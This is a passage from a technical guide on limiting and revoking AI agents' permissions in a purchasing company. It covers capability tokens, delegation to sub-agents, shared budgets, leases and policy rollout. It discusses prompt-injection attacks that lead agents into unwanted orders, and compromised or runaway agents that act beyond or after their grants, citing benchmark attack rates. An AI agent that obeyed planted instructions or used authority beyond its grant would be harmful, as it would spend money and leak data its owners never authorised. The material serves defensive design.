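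Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, performs the missing check. It allows a call only if the policy lists the tool, values such as the recipient are on an allowed list, the amount is an ordinary number within the ceiling, and the call has an identifier that guards against duplicates. It rejects everything else, including any call that causes an error. In tests it rejected all 48 prepared unauthorised calls and allowed all 10 legitimate ones. Ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate how often it would wrongly block real purchases.

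### OAuth scopes and rich authorization requests

Most online services handle grants with OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a service on someone's behalf. The program asks an authorisation server for access, the person or an administrator consents, and the server issues an access token. The token usually lists scopes, which are short text labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "data:read" and "data:write" as examples, with code that checks whether the token's list includes the scope an operation requires. Because the label contains no amount, this check treats a $50 order and a $50,000 order the same way.

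The company could invent more specific labels, such as "orders-under-500". But with four spending limits, three suppliers and five delivery sites, it would need 60 labels to cover every combination.

RFC 9396 offers a better way. It is a proposed internet standard from May 2023, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*. It replaces the label with a structured description of what the program wants to do. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a program requests permission to pay €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The purchasing company might describe its sub-agent's permission like this:

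```
{
  "type": "spare_parts_order",
  "actions": ["place_order"],
  "identifier": "pump-overhaul",
  "suppliers": ["S-014", "S-022", "S-031"],
  "max_amount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00"},
  "max_orders": 4
}
```

The standard requires a "type" field and suggests common fields such as "actions" and "identifier". The company has to define any other fields and program its ordering service to apply them. The authorisation server must refuse a description with an unknown type or field, so a limit with a misspelt name causes an error instead of an unlimited grant.

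A description grants every combination of the items in its lists. If the company lists two actions (placing and cancelling orders) and two order books (spare parts and office supplies), the agent can place and cancel orders in both books. To let it place orders in one book and only cancel them in the other, the company has to write two descriptions.

Letting each service define its own types of authorization details is flexible, but programs then have to get the definitions from documentation or by private agreement. In the draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (2026) proposes machine-readable descriptions of the types that programs can look up, and a standard way for services to report missing details.

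### Access lists and capability tokens

A company can keep a grant with the service that enforces it or with the agent instance that uses it. With an access list, the ordering service stores a line such as "PA-217/2 may place orders of up to $500". The instance proves its identity, and the service looks up the line. With a capability token, the instance carries the permission. The service checks that the token is genuine and covers the request, and it doesn't need an existing record of the instance.

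Access lists make permissions simple to withdraw. The company deletes the agent's line, and the agent's next request fails unless a gateway is reusing an earlier decision. But every service's list needs a line for each of the 1,200 instances, and somebody has to add each new sub-agent before it can work.

Capability tokens suit sub-agents better than access lists do, because a parent agent can pass on a permission without anyone editing a list. Withdrawing the permission is harder, because the company has no list entry to delete. The signed token stays valid until it expires, unless the service also checks a current record.

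Many designs therefore combine the two. AGENTCAP's tokens are signed, but its gateway also checks on every call whether the operator has revoked the token and how many uses remain. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro gives the agent only a handle, a reference that means nothing outside the system, and the system looks up the permission behind it each time the agent uses it. In both designs, a withdrawal takes effect at the next check, but a record must be reachable for every call they cover.

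The check takes little time. In Muruaga's test on an otherwise idle machine, 99% of full decisions took 0.24 milliseconds or less. That excludes network time, which would probably account for most of the delay in practice. The purchasing company makes 7,200 calls a minute, and most of them presumably search catalogues or compare prices. It could rely on the token alone for searches and comparisons, and consult the current record for every order.

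### The confused deputy

The choice between lists and tokens also affects the confused deputy problem, which Norman Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the records. The compiler was acting for two parties and had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each write.

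*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for agents as a case in which the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user instructing it is not. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, and it answers. In the purchasing company, a trainee with a $100 limit might ask an agent with a $500 limit to order a $400 tool.

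The service can fix this by using the field that records whom the agent acts for. It allows only what both the agent and that person may do, so the trainee's request is limited to $100. The service can't make this check with an access list that contains only the agent's name.

Capability tokens solve Hardy's original case in another way. The user would have had to pass a permission for the output file along with its name, and a user without permission for the billing file could not have passed one. For agents, this works only if the harness attaches the permission that came with the request. If the harness pools all of an instance's tokens and picks whichever one fits the call, the problem returns.

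Neither remedy deals with planted instructions. Suppose a supplier's web page induces an agent to buy filters. The buyer behind the agent is allowed to buy filters, so comparing the two sets of permissions would not detect the problem. AGENTCAP therefore also tracks where certain values came from. A policy can mark the recipient of a payment as protected. The system then refuses the payment if the recipient's name appeared only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent had retrieved, but accepts it if the user named the recipient in the task.

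This check fits payments better than purchasing, where the agent's job is often to find a supplier the buyer has not named. The company could mark its own catalogue as trusted, but then anyone who can edit the catalogue can influence orders. A list of approved suppliers is cruder but easier to maintain.

### Narrowing a grant for a sub-agent

When PA-217 gives part of its work to a sub-agent, it can request a second, narrower token from the authorisation server. The harness can narrow some kinds of token itself, without contacting the server or showing the token to the model.

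Macaroons, introduced in 2014, are one such kind. They use the HMAC function, which turns a key and a piece of text into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The issuer has a secret key K and computes the first code from the token's identifier, s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). To add a condition such as "at most $200 an order", the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, condition) and passes on the identifier, the condition and s₁, but keeps s₀. The service also has K, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches s₁. A sub-agent can add further conditions in the same way, but it cannot remove one, because that would require s₀, which it cannot work out from s₁.

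Every service that checks macaroons needs the secret key, which also lets it create new ones. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without being able to issue one. Biscuit also has a small logical language for writing conditions. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent identity and delegation, builds on Biscuit and has standard conditions for the tools an agent may use, its budget, the depth of delegation and the time by which it must act.

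The issuer takes no part in the narrowing, so it may have no record of the sub-agent's token, which can make it harder to withdraw permissions along a chain of delegation.

Attenuation can be stated exactly. Write P(g) for the set of requests that a grant g allows. A child grant g′ attenuates its parent g if

P(g′) ⊆ P(g),

meaning that every request the child may make is one the parent may also make. Suppose the parent may spend up to $500 an order with suppliers A and B. A child that may spend up to $200 with supplier A satisfies the rule. A child that may spend only $50, but with supplier C, does not. If the rule holds at every step, an instance at the end of a long chain can make no request that the first grant ruled out.

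Muruaga has the surrounding system calculate the child agent's grant rather than relying on the parent agent's judgement. The grant includes only the resources, actions and classes of data that appear in both the parent's grant and the description of the child's role. If the parent may order pumps and filters and the role covers filters and paint, the child may order only filters. In AGENTCAP, the child's grant covers the same action and resource as the parent's, but it can't allow more uses or expire later. It must also allow fewer further levels of delegation, so every chain of delegation eventually ends.

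The comparison is harder with RFC 9396 because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues point out, no standard method exists for deciding whether one description covers more or less access than another. "Write" may include "read" in one service but not in another. A child's description that leaves out the "suppliers" field is shorter than its parent's but may allow more, because the ordering service may interpret the missing field as permission to use any supplier. The company therefore has to write comparison rules for each type it defines.

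### Why two sub-agents can overspend

Attenuation applies to each child separately, so several children together can exceed the parent's permission. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two child agents, each of which may also buy one item. Each child has exactly the parent's permission, so both satisfy the rule, but together they can buy two items.

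The same happens with money. Suppose PA-217 has $2,000 for the pump overhaul and gives each of its two sub-agents a limit of $2,000. If it keeps its own limit too, the three instances can spend $6,000. In general, a rule that each child's budget b₁, b₂, …, bₙ must not exceed the parent's budget b allows the children to spend up to n × b between them. The company actually needs

(spent by the parent) + (spent by all its children) ≤ b.

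A token cannot enforce this by itself, because it does not record what other instances have spent. *AIP* states that its budgets cap each token separately and that the surrounding software has to control total spending. AGENTCAP's published rule compares each child only with its parent, so two children could each receive the parent's full number of uses unless the gateway counts their uses together. Muruaga requires each child to inherit the amount already spent higher up the chain, but the proof follows a single line of descent, so two children of the same parent still need a common count.

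The simplest solution is to divide the money. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, deducts a child agent's allowance from its parent's. PA-217 could give its sub-agents $800 and $700 and keep $500, and the total would remain $2,000. An early version of the library accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by delegating a negative one, but a later version fixed this. A drawback of dividing the money is that one sub-agent may have to stop because it is $50 short while the other has $400 it will never use.

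Zhou and Zhang recommend instead a shared budget from which instances reserve money before they spend it. Suppose $400 of the $2,000 is left, and two sub-agents want to place orders for $300 and $350 at the same moment. If each reads the balance and then orders, both see $400 and go ahead, and total spending reaches $2,250. The budget service therefore has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. It completes the instruction "reserve $300 if at least $300 is free" before handling any other request. The first sub-agent gets its $300, and the service refuses the second's request for $350 because only $100 is left.

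What happens next depends on the outcome of the order:

- If the supplier accepts it, the budget service records the $300 as spent.
- If the order definitely fails, the service releases the money.
- If the connection breaks and nobody knows whether the order went through, the $300 stays reserved until somebody has asked the supplier.

An agent that doesn't know whether an order went through may also buy the same thing twice. Zhou and Zhang recommend using the same identifier for every attempt, so that the ordering service can recognise a repeat. Ordinary software resends the identical request, but an agent may change its plan after a failure, splitting the order in two or trying another supplier. The repeat then no longer resembles the original. The harness should therefore attach the identifier to the need, such as "seals for pump 4", rather than to the text of one request.

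A shared budget makes every order depend on another service, and if that service is down, the company must choose between stopping purchases and risking overspending. For orders, the safer choice is to fail closed, refusing them until the service returns. A shared budget can also cap spending across the whole fleet. Without that cap, 1,200 instances with a limit of $500 an order can commit $600,000 by placing one order each.

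### Permitted actions that are harmful together

An instance can also do harm by combining actions that are each within its limits. A purchasing agent that may both add suppliers to the approved list and order from approved suppliers can in effect order from anyone. Accountants have long divided such duties between people.

Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden combinations of actions and a history of what each session has done. It refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, and a sub-agent inherits all of its parent's prohibitions. As with the shared budget, the system has to decide on requests one at a time, or two sub-agents could each perform half of a combination at the same time. Three to nine forbidden pairs were enough for each area Muruaga tested, but the protection depends on the list being complete. With the complete list, the system blocked all 544 attempted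 data thefts in InjecAgent, a public set of tests, while 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

If a grant depends on what a session has already accessed, the record of that access has to outlast the grant that allowed it. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a session that has read sensitive data stays marked as having read it after its access ends, because the data may still be in the agent's context. Sub-agents inherit the mark, and an agent cannot clear it by asking for a new session.

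### How much legitimate work narrow grants block

The narrower the grant, the more often it will stop an agent from doing something useful. *Lingering Authority* and *AGENTCAP* both measured this.

Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, works from a contract written before a coding task begins. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what is always forbidden, and which events end a temporary grant. If a request for another file matches a rule in the contract, PORTICO creates a handle for that file and that kind of use, which the agent can use from its next step. The grant ends when, for instance, PORTICO itself has run the tests and they have passed. The agent cannot end the grant by saying it has finished. To use the file again, the agent needs a new grant based on a new event.

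The main tests used the model Qwen3-Coder 30B and repeated each task five times. In 17 tasks with tempting but forbidden resources within reach, an agent with full access broke the contract in every run. The violation rate was 82% with a fixed list of allowed tools, 86% with a sandbox and zero with PORTICO. PORTICO blocked actions using the same contract that the tests used to score them, so the zero shows only that it enforced the contract, not whether the contract was right.

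Another 37 tasks legitimately required permissions beyond the agent's initial grant. The agent completed 180 of 185 runs with the fixed list of tools and 161 with PORTICO. When Santos-Grueiro removed the option of requesting more access, leaving the agent with only its narrow initial grant, the success rate fell to 21%. Widening grants by rule thus recovered most of the lost work. The causes of the remaining failures included overly narrow grants, missing options for requesting access, and mistakes by the model, so not all of them were wrongful refusals.

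To isolate the effect of ending grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all 10 runs of one test. Afterwards, the version without withdrawal let the agent read the temporary file again in every run, and PORTICO always refused. In six further cases, every attempt to write with an old handle succeeded without withdrawal, and none did under PORTICO. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they mainly confirm that the software works as intended. PORTICO completed only 31 of 42 supplementary runs on real software projects, while the version without withdrawal completed all of them. Some contracts ended a grant too early or provided no way to renew it.

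AGENTCAP issues a separate token for almost every action. In its banking example, a grant to send money covers one transfer to a protected recipient, within 30 seconds and for one of two purposes. The agent must first have obtained permission to check the balance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, and on InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the share fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4.

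The following table shows what the systems cost in completed tasks.

| System and test | Comparison | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PORTICO, 185 coding runs | Fixed list of tools | 10.3 points |
| AGENTCAP, 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks | No added control | 3.1 points (GPT-4o), 7.2 (GPT-5.4) |
| AGENTCAP, 51 InjecAgent tasks without attacks | No added control | 11.7 points (GPT-4o), 5.9 (GPT-5.4) |
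| Muruaga's system, 949 AgentDojo tasks with attacks | No added control | 13.9 points, or 8.6 with simulated approvals |

The AGENTCAP figures come from single runs on few tasks. A fall of 3.1 points on AgentDojo is three tasks out of 97, and 11.7 points on InjecAgent is about six out of 51, so the differences between the models may be due to chance. For all three systems, the people who wrote the policies also knew what the tasks would be, which the purchasing company will not. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the descriptions of the tools and tasks and fixed them before the tests. Buyers will ask for things that nobody foresaw, so the company should expect more wrongful refusals than there were in the tests.

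Narrow policies can also contradict themselves. AGENTCAP includes a program that checks a policy before use. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could ever obtain the permission to delete a customer, because the conditions for getting it conflicted with a rule about forbidden combinations. Without such a check, the company would discover the mistake only when an agent failed.

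A refusal can also affect an agent's other permissions. AGENTCAP keeps a trust score for each agent and lowers it by 30% after every anomaly, including every refusal. From the default starting score of 0.8, three refusals in a row bring it to 0.27, and the system then revokes all the agent's permissions. This contains an agent that is testing the limits of its grant, but it would also stop a purchasing agent if a badly written policy kept refusing its legitimate request.

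### Narrow grants and approval fatigue

A company that finds its grants too narrow can have a person approve actions the grants don't cover. But people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading them (approval fatigue), so the approval step takes time and prevents little.

If each of the 400 purchasing agents, together with its sub-agents, places ten orders a day, approving them all at 30 seconds each takes more than 33 hours of staff time a day. If only one order in twenty needs approval, the work takes an hour and 40 minutes a day, and a buyer might have the patience to look at each one.

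Muruaga scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data are, and requires a person's approval only above a threshold. Each approval covers one action with its exact values and works once, so a buyer who approves a $700 order from one supplier has approved nothing else. In the tests, approvals reduced the drop in task completion from 13.9 points to 8.6. Muruaga simulated the approver, so this result doesn't account for delays, careless consent or mistaken refusals by real people.

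Rules can replace many approvals. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives each agent a small baseline of permissions and a wider envelope set by its owner. The system can grant more permissions within the envelope as the task requires, but granting any outside it requires a policy change. PORTICO's contracts work similarly. Existing products let people set some boundaries in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists commands, network access, code repositories and credentials among the things users can restrict. A purchasing company would have to add limits on amounts and suppliers.

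Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent should first look for a plan that fits its current grant and request more only if it finds none. They also propose reusing an approval for as long as its conditions hold, and grouping several calls that carry out one decision into a single request. For example, a buyer could approve "seals, bolts and gaskets for pump 4, up to $900 in total" once, and the shared budget would enforce the total. The agent should explain in its request what additional access it would gain and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

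It makes sense for the purchasing company to give each agent instance a narrow grant, with limits wide enough for ordinary variations, and have a person review the few orders outside those limits. The company can adjust the limits using its own records. If buyers approve nearly every request of a certain kind, either those requests are harmless and a rule should cover them, or the buyers have stopped reading them. Having someone who did not approve those orders check a sample would help the company tell which.

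## Deciding how long a grant lasts

The narrow grant for the sub-agent that orders pump parts expires at 17:00. To end it sooner, the company has to notice a problem, find every copy of the permission and get a message to each service that accepts it, and any of these steps can fail. Expiry works even if no message arrives, because the service needs only the expiry time on the token and a roughly correct clock. Expiry would also have stopped last spring's trial installation if the company had given it a token instead of a static key.

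The revocation window is the longest time an instance can still use a grant somewhere after it has been withdrawn. If services check tokens without asking the issuer, the window is at least as long as the token's remaining life.

Expiry stops new requests, but a queued order can still go out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* points out that a service may complete a job it has accepted without checking the token again.

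### Five lifetimes that can differ

| What has a lifetime | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | The credential that an instance shows to a service | 60 minutes |
| Refresh token | A credential that the harness exchanges for new access tokens | 30 days |
| Session | One continuous run of an instance, with its instructions and context | From 09:00 until the harness ends it |
| Task | The job the instance is there to do | The pump overhaul, until 30 November |
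| Human approval | A buyer's consent to one order outside the normal limits | Until the instance uses it, or until a deadline |

An instance has lingering authority when its access token outlasts its task. If it finishes its work at 12:05 and the token is valid until 12:40, it could make another 210 calls in those 35 minutes. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) warns that anyone who steals a token valid for hours can repeatedly use it to perform the same operation, such as booking a hotel. The risk is greater when agents pause and resume unpredictably. For example, a purchasing agent doesn't need a valid token while it waits two hours for a supplier's quote.

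The refresh token's lifetime usually matters more than the access token's. A company that issues 5-minute access tokens and a 30-day refresh token has in effect granted 30 days of access, unless it is prepared to refuse a renewal.

In a long session, an instance that renews its token after noon may also receive the new $500 limit while its instructions still give the limit as $5,000. It then keeps proposing orders that the gateway refuses. This is safe but wasteful, and anyone monitoring the refusals may mistake them for misbehaviour.

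Approvals need their own deadline. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that keeps agents' keys in secure hardware. As in Muruaga's system, each approval covers one exact action and works once. This prevents reuse, but an instance can still act on an old approval. If a buyer approves a $700 order on Monday and the instance places it on Friday, the part may no longer be needed, even if the price is the same.

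### A sub-agent's token that outlasts its parent's

Suppose PA-217 receives a 60-minute token at 11:00 and passes work to a sub-agent at 11:59. If the sub-agent receives a standard 60-minute token, it can work until 12:59, although its parent's token expires at noon. Even if the company refuses to renew the parent's token, the sub-agent can make up to 354 calls after noon. It could also delegate to another sub-agent at 12:58 and extend the work by nearly another hour.

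The issuer can prevent this with AGENTCAP's rule that a child's grant can't expire later than its parent's. *Agent Authenticator* and Yakung's (2026) *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, an individual proposal for short-lived agent credentials, have the same rule. In the example, the sub-agent's token would last only one minute, so the harness should renew the parent's token before it delegates. The rule doesn't help if the company withdraws the parent's grant early, because the sub-agent's token stays valid until the parent's original expiry. The company then needs active revocation, which a later section covers.

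### Leases and heartbeats

A lease is a permission that lapses unless its holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for a computer network in which workstations kept local copies of files. A workstation could use its copy for, say, 10 seconds without asking the file server. To change the file, the server had to get approval from every workstation with a lease on it. If the server couldn't reach one of them, it waited until that lease ran out. This kept any workstation with a working clock from using an outdated copy.

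Access tokens expire, as leases do, but the company introduced version 8 without waiting for existing tokens to expire, so the old and new limits were both in use for up to an hour.

Gray and Cheriton found that in their system, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to 10% of what checking at every access would have required. Longer leases reduced it little further. The purchasing company would see a similar pattern. If its services checked every call with the issuer, the issuer would receive 120 requests a second. With 5-minute tokens it would receive 4 a second, or 97% fewer, and with 60-minute tokens about 0.33. A lifetime of a few seconds would save nothing, because each instance makes a call only every 10 seconds and would need a new token each time.

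*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies the idea to sub-agents. The parent signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and a sub-agent must include a recent one whenever it identifies itself to a service. The service checks the signature with a stored copy of the parent's public key and accepts heartbeats up to 30 seconds old by its own clock. If the operator stops the parent, its sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds, plus any clock error. A purchasing sub-agent could make four calls in that time.

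Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, tested the design with five agents based on GPT-4o-mini. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds after their parent stopped, and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats and a 20-second bound, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

Short leases also stop legitimate work when heartbeats go missing. In Deochake's simulation, which dropped 10% of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests with the 30-second limit and 1.11% with a 10-second limit. Real network faults tend to affect many messages at once, so a longer fault could stop all of a parent's sub-agents together. A fast clock also makes a service refuse valid heartbeats, while a service whose clock was 30 seconds slow accepted old ones for up to 70 seconds.

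A heartbeat shows that the parent is running, but not that its grant is current. At noon all 400 purchasing agents were running normally, so their heartbeats would have kept the $5,000 limit valid in every sub-agent's credential. To prevent this, the company would have to stop heartbeats from any parent that had not moved to version 8.

### Time limits and use limits

If the company withdraws a grant just after the issuer has signed a 60-minute token, the instance can make 360 more calls, compared with 30 for a 5-minute token. If token ages are spread evenly across the fleet, instances can make half as many calls on average.

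An instance can also speed up, for example because it is stuck in a loop or somebody has taken control of it. A time limit then lets it make more calls, whereas a limit on the number of calls per token allows the same number at any speed.

| Limit on each token | Further calls at 6 a minute | Further calls at 60 a minute | Renewals a second for 1,200 instances at 6 calls a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
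| 60 minutes | 360 | 3,600 | 0.33 |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 300 | 4 |
| 20 calls | 20 | 20 | 6 |

These figures hold if the clocks are synchronized and the gateway discards a stored decision when the token used to make it expires. If the gateway keeps the decision longer, a 5-minute token and a 5-minute policy cache could together allow 10 minutes of calls.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, recommends use limits for fast agents. According to the paper, no mechanism can yet guarantee timely revocation along a chain of delegated tokens.

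A limit on how many times a token can be used needs something to keep count, because a signed token doesn't change when an instance uses it. If the harness keeps the count, an attacker who controls the harness can ignore the limit. If one gateway handles all the calls, it can count them without contacting the issuer. But if an instance can use the same token with several services, they have to share a count and check it on every call. They could just as easily check whether the grant is still valid, which would reduce the exposure to almost nothing.

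Like the narrow grant for pump parts, such a token should have an expiry time as well as a limit on uses. The company could issue tokens that expire after 20 calls or 60 minutes, whichever comes first.

### Revocation as a cache-coherence problem

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares these approaches using the theory of cache coherence from computer hardware. Each processor in a computer keeps its own copies of data from main memory. When one processor changes a value, the other copies become outdated, and cache coherence means keeping them consistent. In Parakhin's model, a token is a copy of a permission and a revocation is a change to the original.

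MESI, a common hardware protocol, puts each copy of cached data in one of four states, which Parakhin maps to states of a permission. A modified copy corresponds to a permission that its holder may delegate, an exclusive copy to one with a single holder, a shared copy to one that several agents hold, and an invalid copy to one that has been revoked. The model also has temporary states, such as when the issuer has sent a revocation but the agent has not yet acknowledged it. Unauthorised calls happen during this time, so an analysis that treats revocation as instantaneous underestimates them.

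Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity-management company Okta, then derives the maximum number of unauthorised calls under each of four strategies and simulates the strategies in three scenarios. Each combination ran ten times, for 120 runs in all. Simulated time passes in abstract steps called ticks. The table gives the average number of unauthorised calls.

| Strategy | Upper bound | Payment agents | Fast sales agent | Misbehaving agents |
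|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager: the issuer notifies agents at once | speed × network delay | 14.9 | 500 | 108.0 |
| Lazy: agents check at intervals | speed × (network delay + interval) | 35.3 | 2,400 | 10.8 |
| Lease: tokens expire | speed × lifetime | 29.9 | 6,000 | 2,950.8 |
| Use limit: tokens allow *n* calls | *n* for each permission | 32.3 | 50 | 16.0 |

The payment scenario has ten agents in a three-level chain of delegation, and each has a 50% chance of acting each tick. In the sales scenario, one agent makes 100 calls a tick and loses its permission at the start. Its lease lasts 60 ticks and its use limit is 50 calls. In the third scenario, five agents suddenly make 12 calls a tick, and a monitoring system withdraws their permissions automatically.

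Parakhin's main result is that the use limit allowed 120 times fewer unauthorised calls than the lease in the sales scenario. This ratio follows from the settings, since a 60-tick lease at 100 calls a tick allows 6,000 calls and the use limit allows 50. With a limit of 600 calls, the ratio would have been 10. The 184-fold advantage in the third scenario is even less informative, because the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300. No lease could expire, so the figure of 2,950.8 mostly reflects when the simulation ended. Among the payment agents, the use limit did slightly worse than the lease.

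Parakhin also reports that the sales results match the predictions exactly. For the lazy strategy, they match only because the prediction assumes a network delay of one tick, although the scenario specifies five. With a delay of five ticks, the formula gives an upper bound of 2,800, which is higher than the observed 2,400.

No strategy was best in every scenario. Checking at intervals beat immediate notification in the third scenario because the agents happened to check soon after the monitoring system acted, while the notifications took 10 ticks to arrive. So an operator can't rank the strategies without knowing its own network delays and call rates.

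A simulation like this can confirm that a program follows its formulas, but it can't show how often real messages go missing, whether services count correctly, or what a compromised agent would do with its remaining calls. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent might choose the most damaging calls, and that revocation doesn't remove what an agent has already read. The simulation had at most ten agents and no network failures, and in its pseudocode the agents count their own calls. Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about 10 calls a second should not have time-limited credentials. A purchasing instance makes one call every 10 seconds, a hundredth of that rate, so a short time limit is still a reasonable choice for the company.

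### When a task outlasts its token

The pump overhaul takes weeks, which is longer than any access token should sensibly last. South gives the example of an agent that prepares for a new employee's arrival by ordering equipment, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefits. This can take days or weeks, so a token tied to a manager's login session won't cover it. South proposes giving the agent its own lasting identity. The agent can then keep that identity for the whole task while each permission stays short-lived, although a lasting identity is also more valuable to a thief.

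Renewal limits an agent's authority only if the issuer makes a new decision each time. Before it renews a purchasing instance's token, the issuer should check that:

- the register still lists the instance as active, with a current owner
- the task is still open
- the parent's grant is still valid
- the instance is running a policy version the company accepts.

The issuer should then take the limits for the new token from the current policy. If it copies them from the old token, the outdated $5,000 limit survives every renewal, even if each token lasts only 5 minutes. Automatic renewal is fine as long as the checks are also automatic and the issuer can refuse renewal.

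A refused renewal should not leave an order half finished. To place an order, an instance reserves money from the shared budget, sends the order to the supplier and records the result. If its token expires after the first step, the money stays reserved and nobody gets the part. The harness should therefore renew tokens at safe checkpoints, where no operation is incomplete. If the three steps take at most two minutes, the harness should begin them only when the token has at least two minutes left, plus an allowance for clock error. If the issuer refuses to renew, the harness saves the instance's notes, notifies its owner and stops.

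Sometimes a token will still expire between checkpoints, for example because a supplier's system is slow. The company can then issue a much narrower token that allows the instance only to look up the order, cancel it and release the money. It would be a mistake to issue a full new token just for this cleanup.

Some renewals need a person's approval. For these, South recommends the Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard, which sends the request to the approver's device while the agent continues with other work. The agent can check periodically for an answer, or the authorisation server can notify it. If a buyer approves the request three hours later, the issuer should check the policy again before renewing the grant, because the limit may have changed.

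### Choosing a lifetime

The company can begin with the most it is willing to lose through one instance after withdrawing its grant. If that amount is L, the instance can make r harmful calls a minute, and each can cost h, then the token's lifetime in minutes should satisfy

T ≤ L / (r × h).

The rate should be the highest the gateway permits, because a compromised instance may exceed its usual rate. Suppose the company accepts a loss of $5,000 and each order can cost $500. If all six calls a minute could be orders, the token should last no more than 100 seconds. If the gateway limits each instance to one order a minute, the token can last 10 minutes. Searches do much less harm, so they can use a separate token that lasts an hour.

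Short lifetimes make the fleet more dependent on the issuer. During an outage, each instance stops when its token runs out. If expiry times are evenly spread and instances renew only at expiry, an outage of D minutes stops each instance for an average of

D² / (2T) minutes if D is no longer than T, and D − T/2 minutes if it is longer.

A 10-minute outage stops instances for an average of 50 seconds with 60-minute tokens, 5 minutes with 10-minute tokens and 7.5 minutes with 5-minute tokens. Renewing tokens halfway through their life shortens the stoppage, because every instance then has at least half a lifetime left when the outage begins. With 10-minute tokens, the average falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, but instances renew twice as often. Instances should also wait a short random time before they retry, or all 1,200 may contact the issuer as soon as it recovers.

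Suppose an idle instance costs the company 20 cents a minute in late orders. With 10-minute tokens renewed halfway through, a 10-minute issuer outage costs $600. With 60-minute tokens renewed halfway through, the same outage costs nothing because no token expires. But an instance limited to one $500 order a minute could spend $30,000 on a withdrawn 60-minute token, compared with $5,000 on a 10-minute one. If the issuer has one such outage a month, the shorter lifetime costs $7,200 a year. It pays for itself if it prevents the extra $25,000 loss at least once every three years.

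This calculation treats instances separately. If the same planted instruction could reach many of them, the company should set L for the whole group or rely on a shared budget to cap the total. Some actions, such as sending a confidential price list to a competitor, do unacceptable harm the first time. No lifetime is short enough to prevent that, so the service has to check the current grant on every call and refuse the call when it can't.

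## Moving running agents to a new policy version

A service that checks an agent's grant on every call needs the current policy to check it against. After noon, the purchasing company still has to get version 8 of the policy into its gateway and into the instructions of 1,200 running instances. The gateway and the instructions change at different times and by different methods, so the company needs a procedure that covers both.

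### Publishing version 8

The company first numbers and signs the policy. The number must rise with every release so a program can tell which of two policies is newer. The signature lets a gateway check that the policy came from the company and that nobody has altered it. Mindburn, in an undated design note on stale policy, adds issue, start, and expiry times, and a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the content) of the tool interface that the policy covers. If the ordering tool later gains a field for delivery fees, the digests no longer match, which shows the company that it wrote the policy for a different version of the interface.

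For a planned change, the company can send version 8 to its gateways at 11:30 with a start time of noon, and have them discard their stored decisions at noon. The gateways then switch together, apart from small differences between their clocks. An emergency change has to apply on arrival, so some gateways will have it before others.

The company then confirms that version 8 has reached every gateway. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* (2026), the documentation for a product that controls access to and by agents, warns that "a successful save is not yet an enforcement guarantee", because changes take time to reach the enforcement points. Each gateway should therefore report the digest of the policy it has loaded. A direct test is even better. The company sends a $501 order through every gateway from a test identity whose orders the ordering service discards. A gateway that lets the order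 through is still applying version 7, even if it reports the digest of version 8.

Finally, the company sets a minimum accepted version. Once the minimum is 8, the gateway and the ordering service refuse any request with an authorisation issued under version 7. They should read the version from a token or decision signed by the company's systems, since the version a harness reports may be wrong.

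Raising the minimum at noon closes the gap but also stops every instance that hasn't moved yet. When the company reconciled its register, 31 instances were on version 7 and another 5 were on an unknown version, so a minimum of 8 would have stopped up to 36 of the 1,191 registered instances that were running, or 3%. The company can limit the disruption by setting a minimum for each type of action. For example, it might require version 8 for orders immediately and allow catalogue searches under version 7 until the evening. A release that only adds permissions, such as a new approved supplier, needs no new minimum, because an instance on the older version just has fewer options.

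### What a 5-minute cache allows

If the company neither clears the gateway's stored decisions nor raises the minimum, the gateway keeps answering from version 7 for up to 5 minutes. In the worst case, it stored a decision for every instance just before noon:

6 calls a minute × 5 minutes = 30 calls per instance

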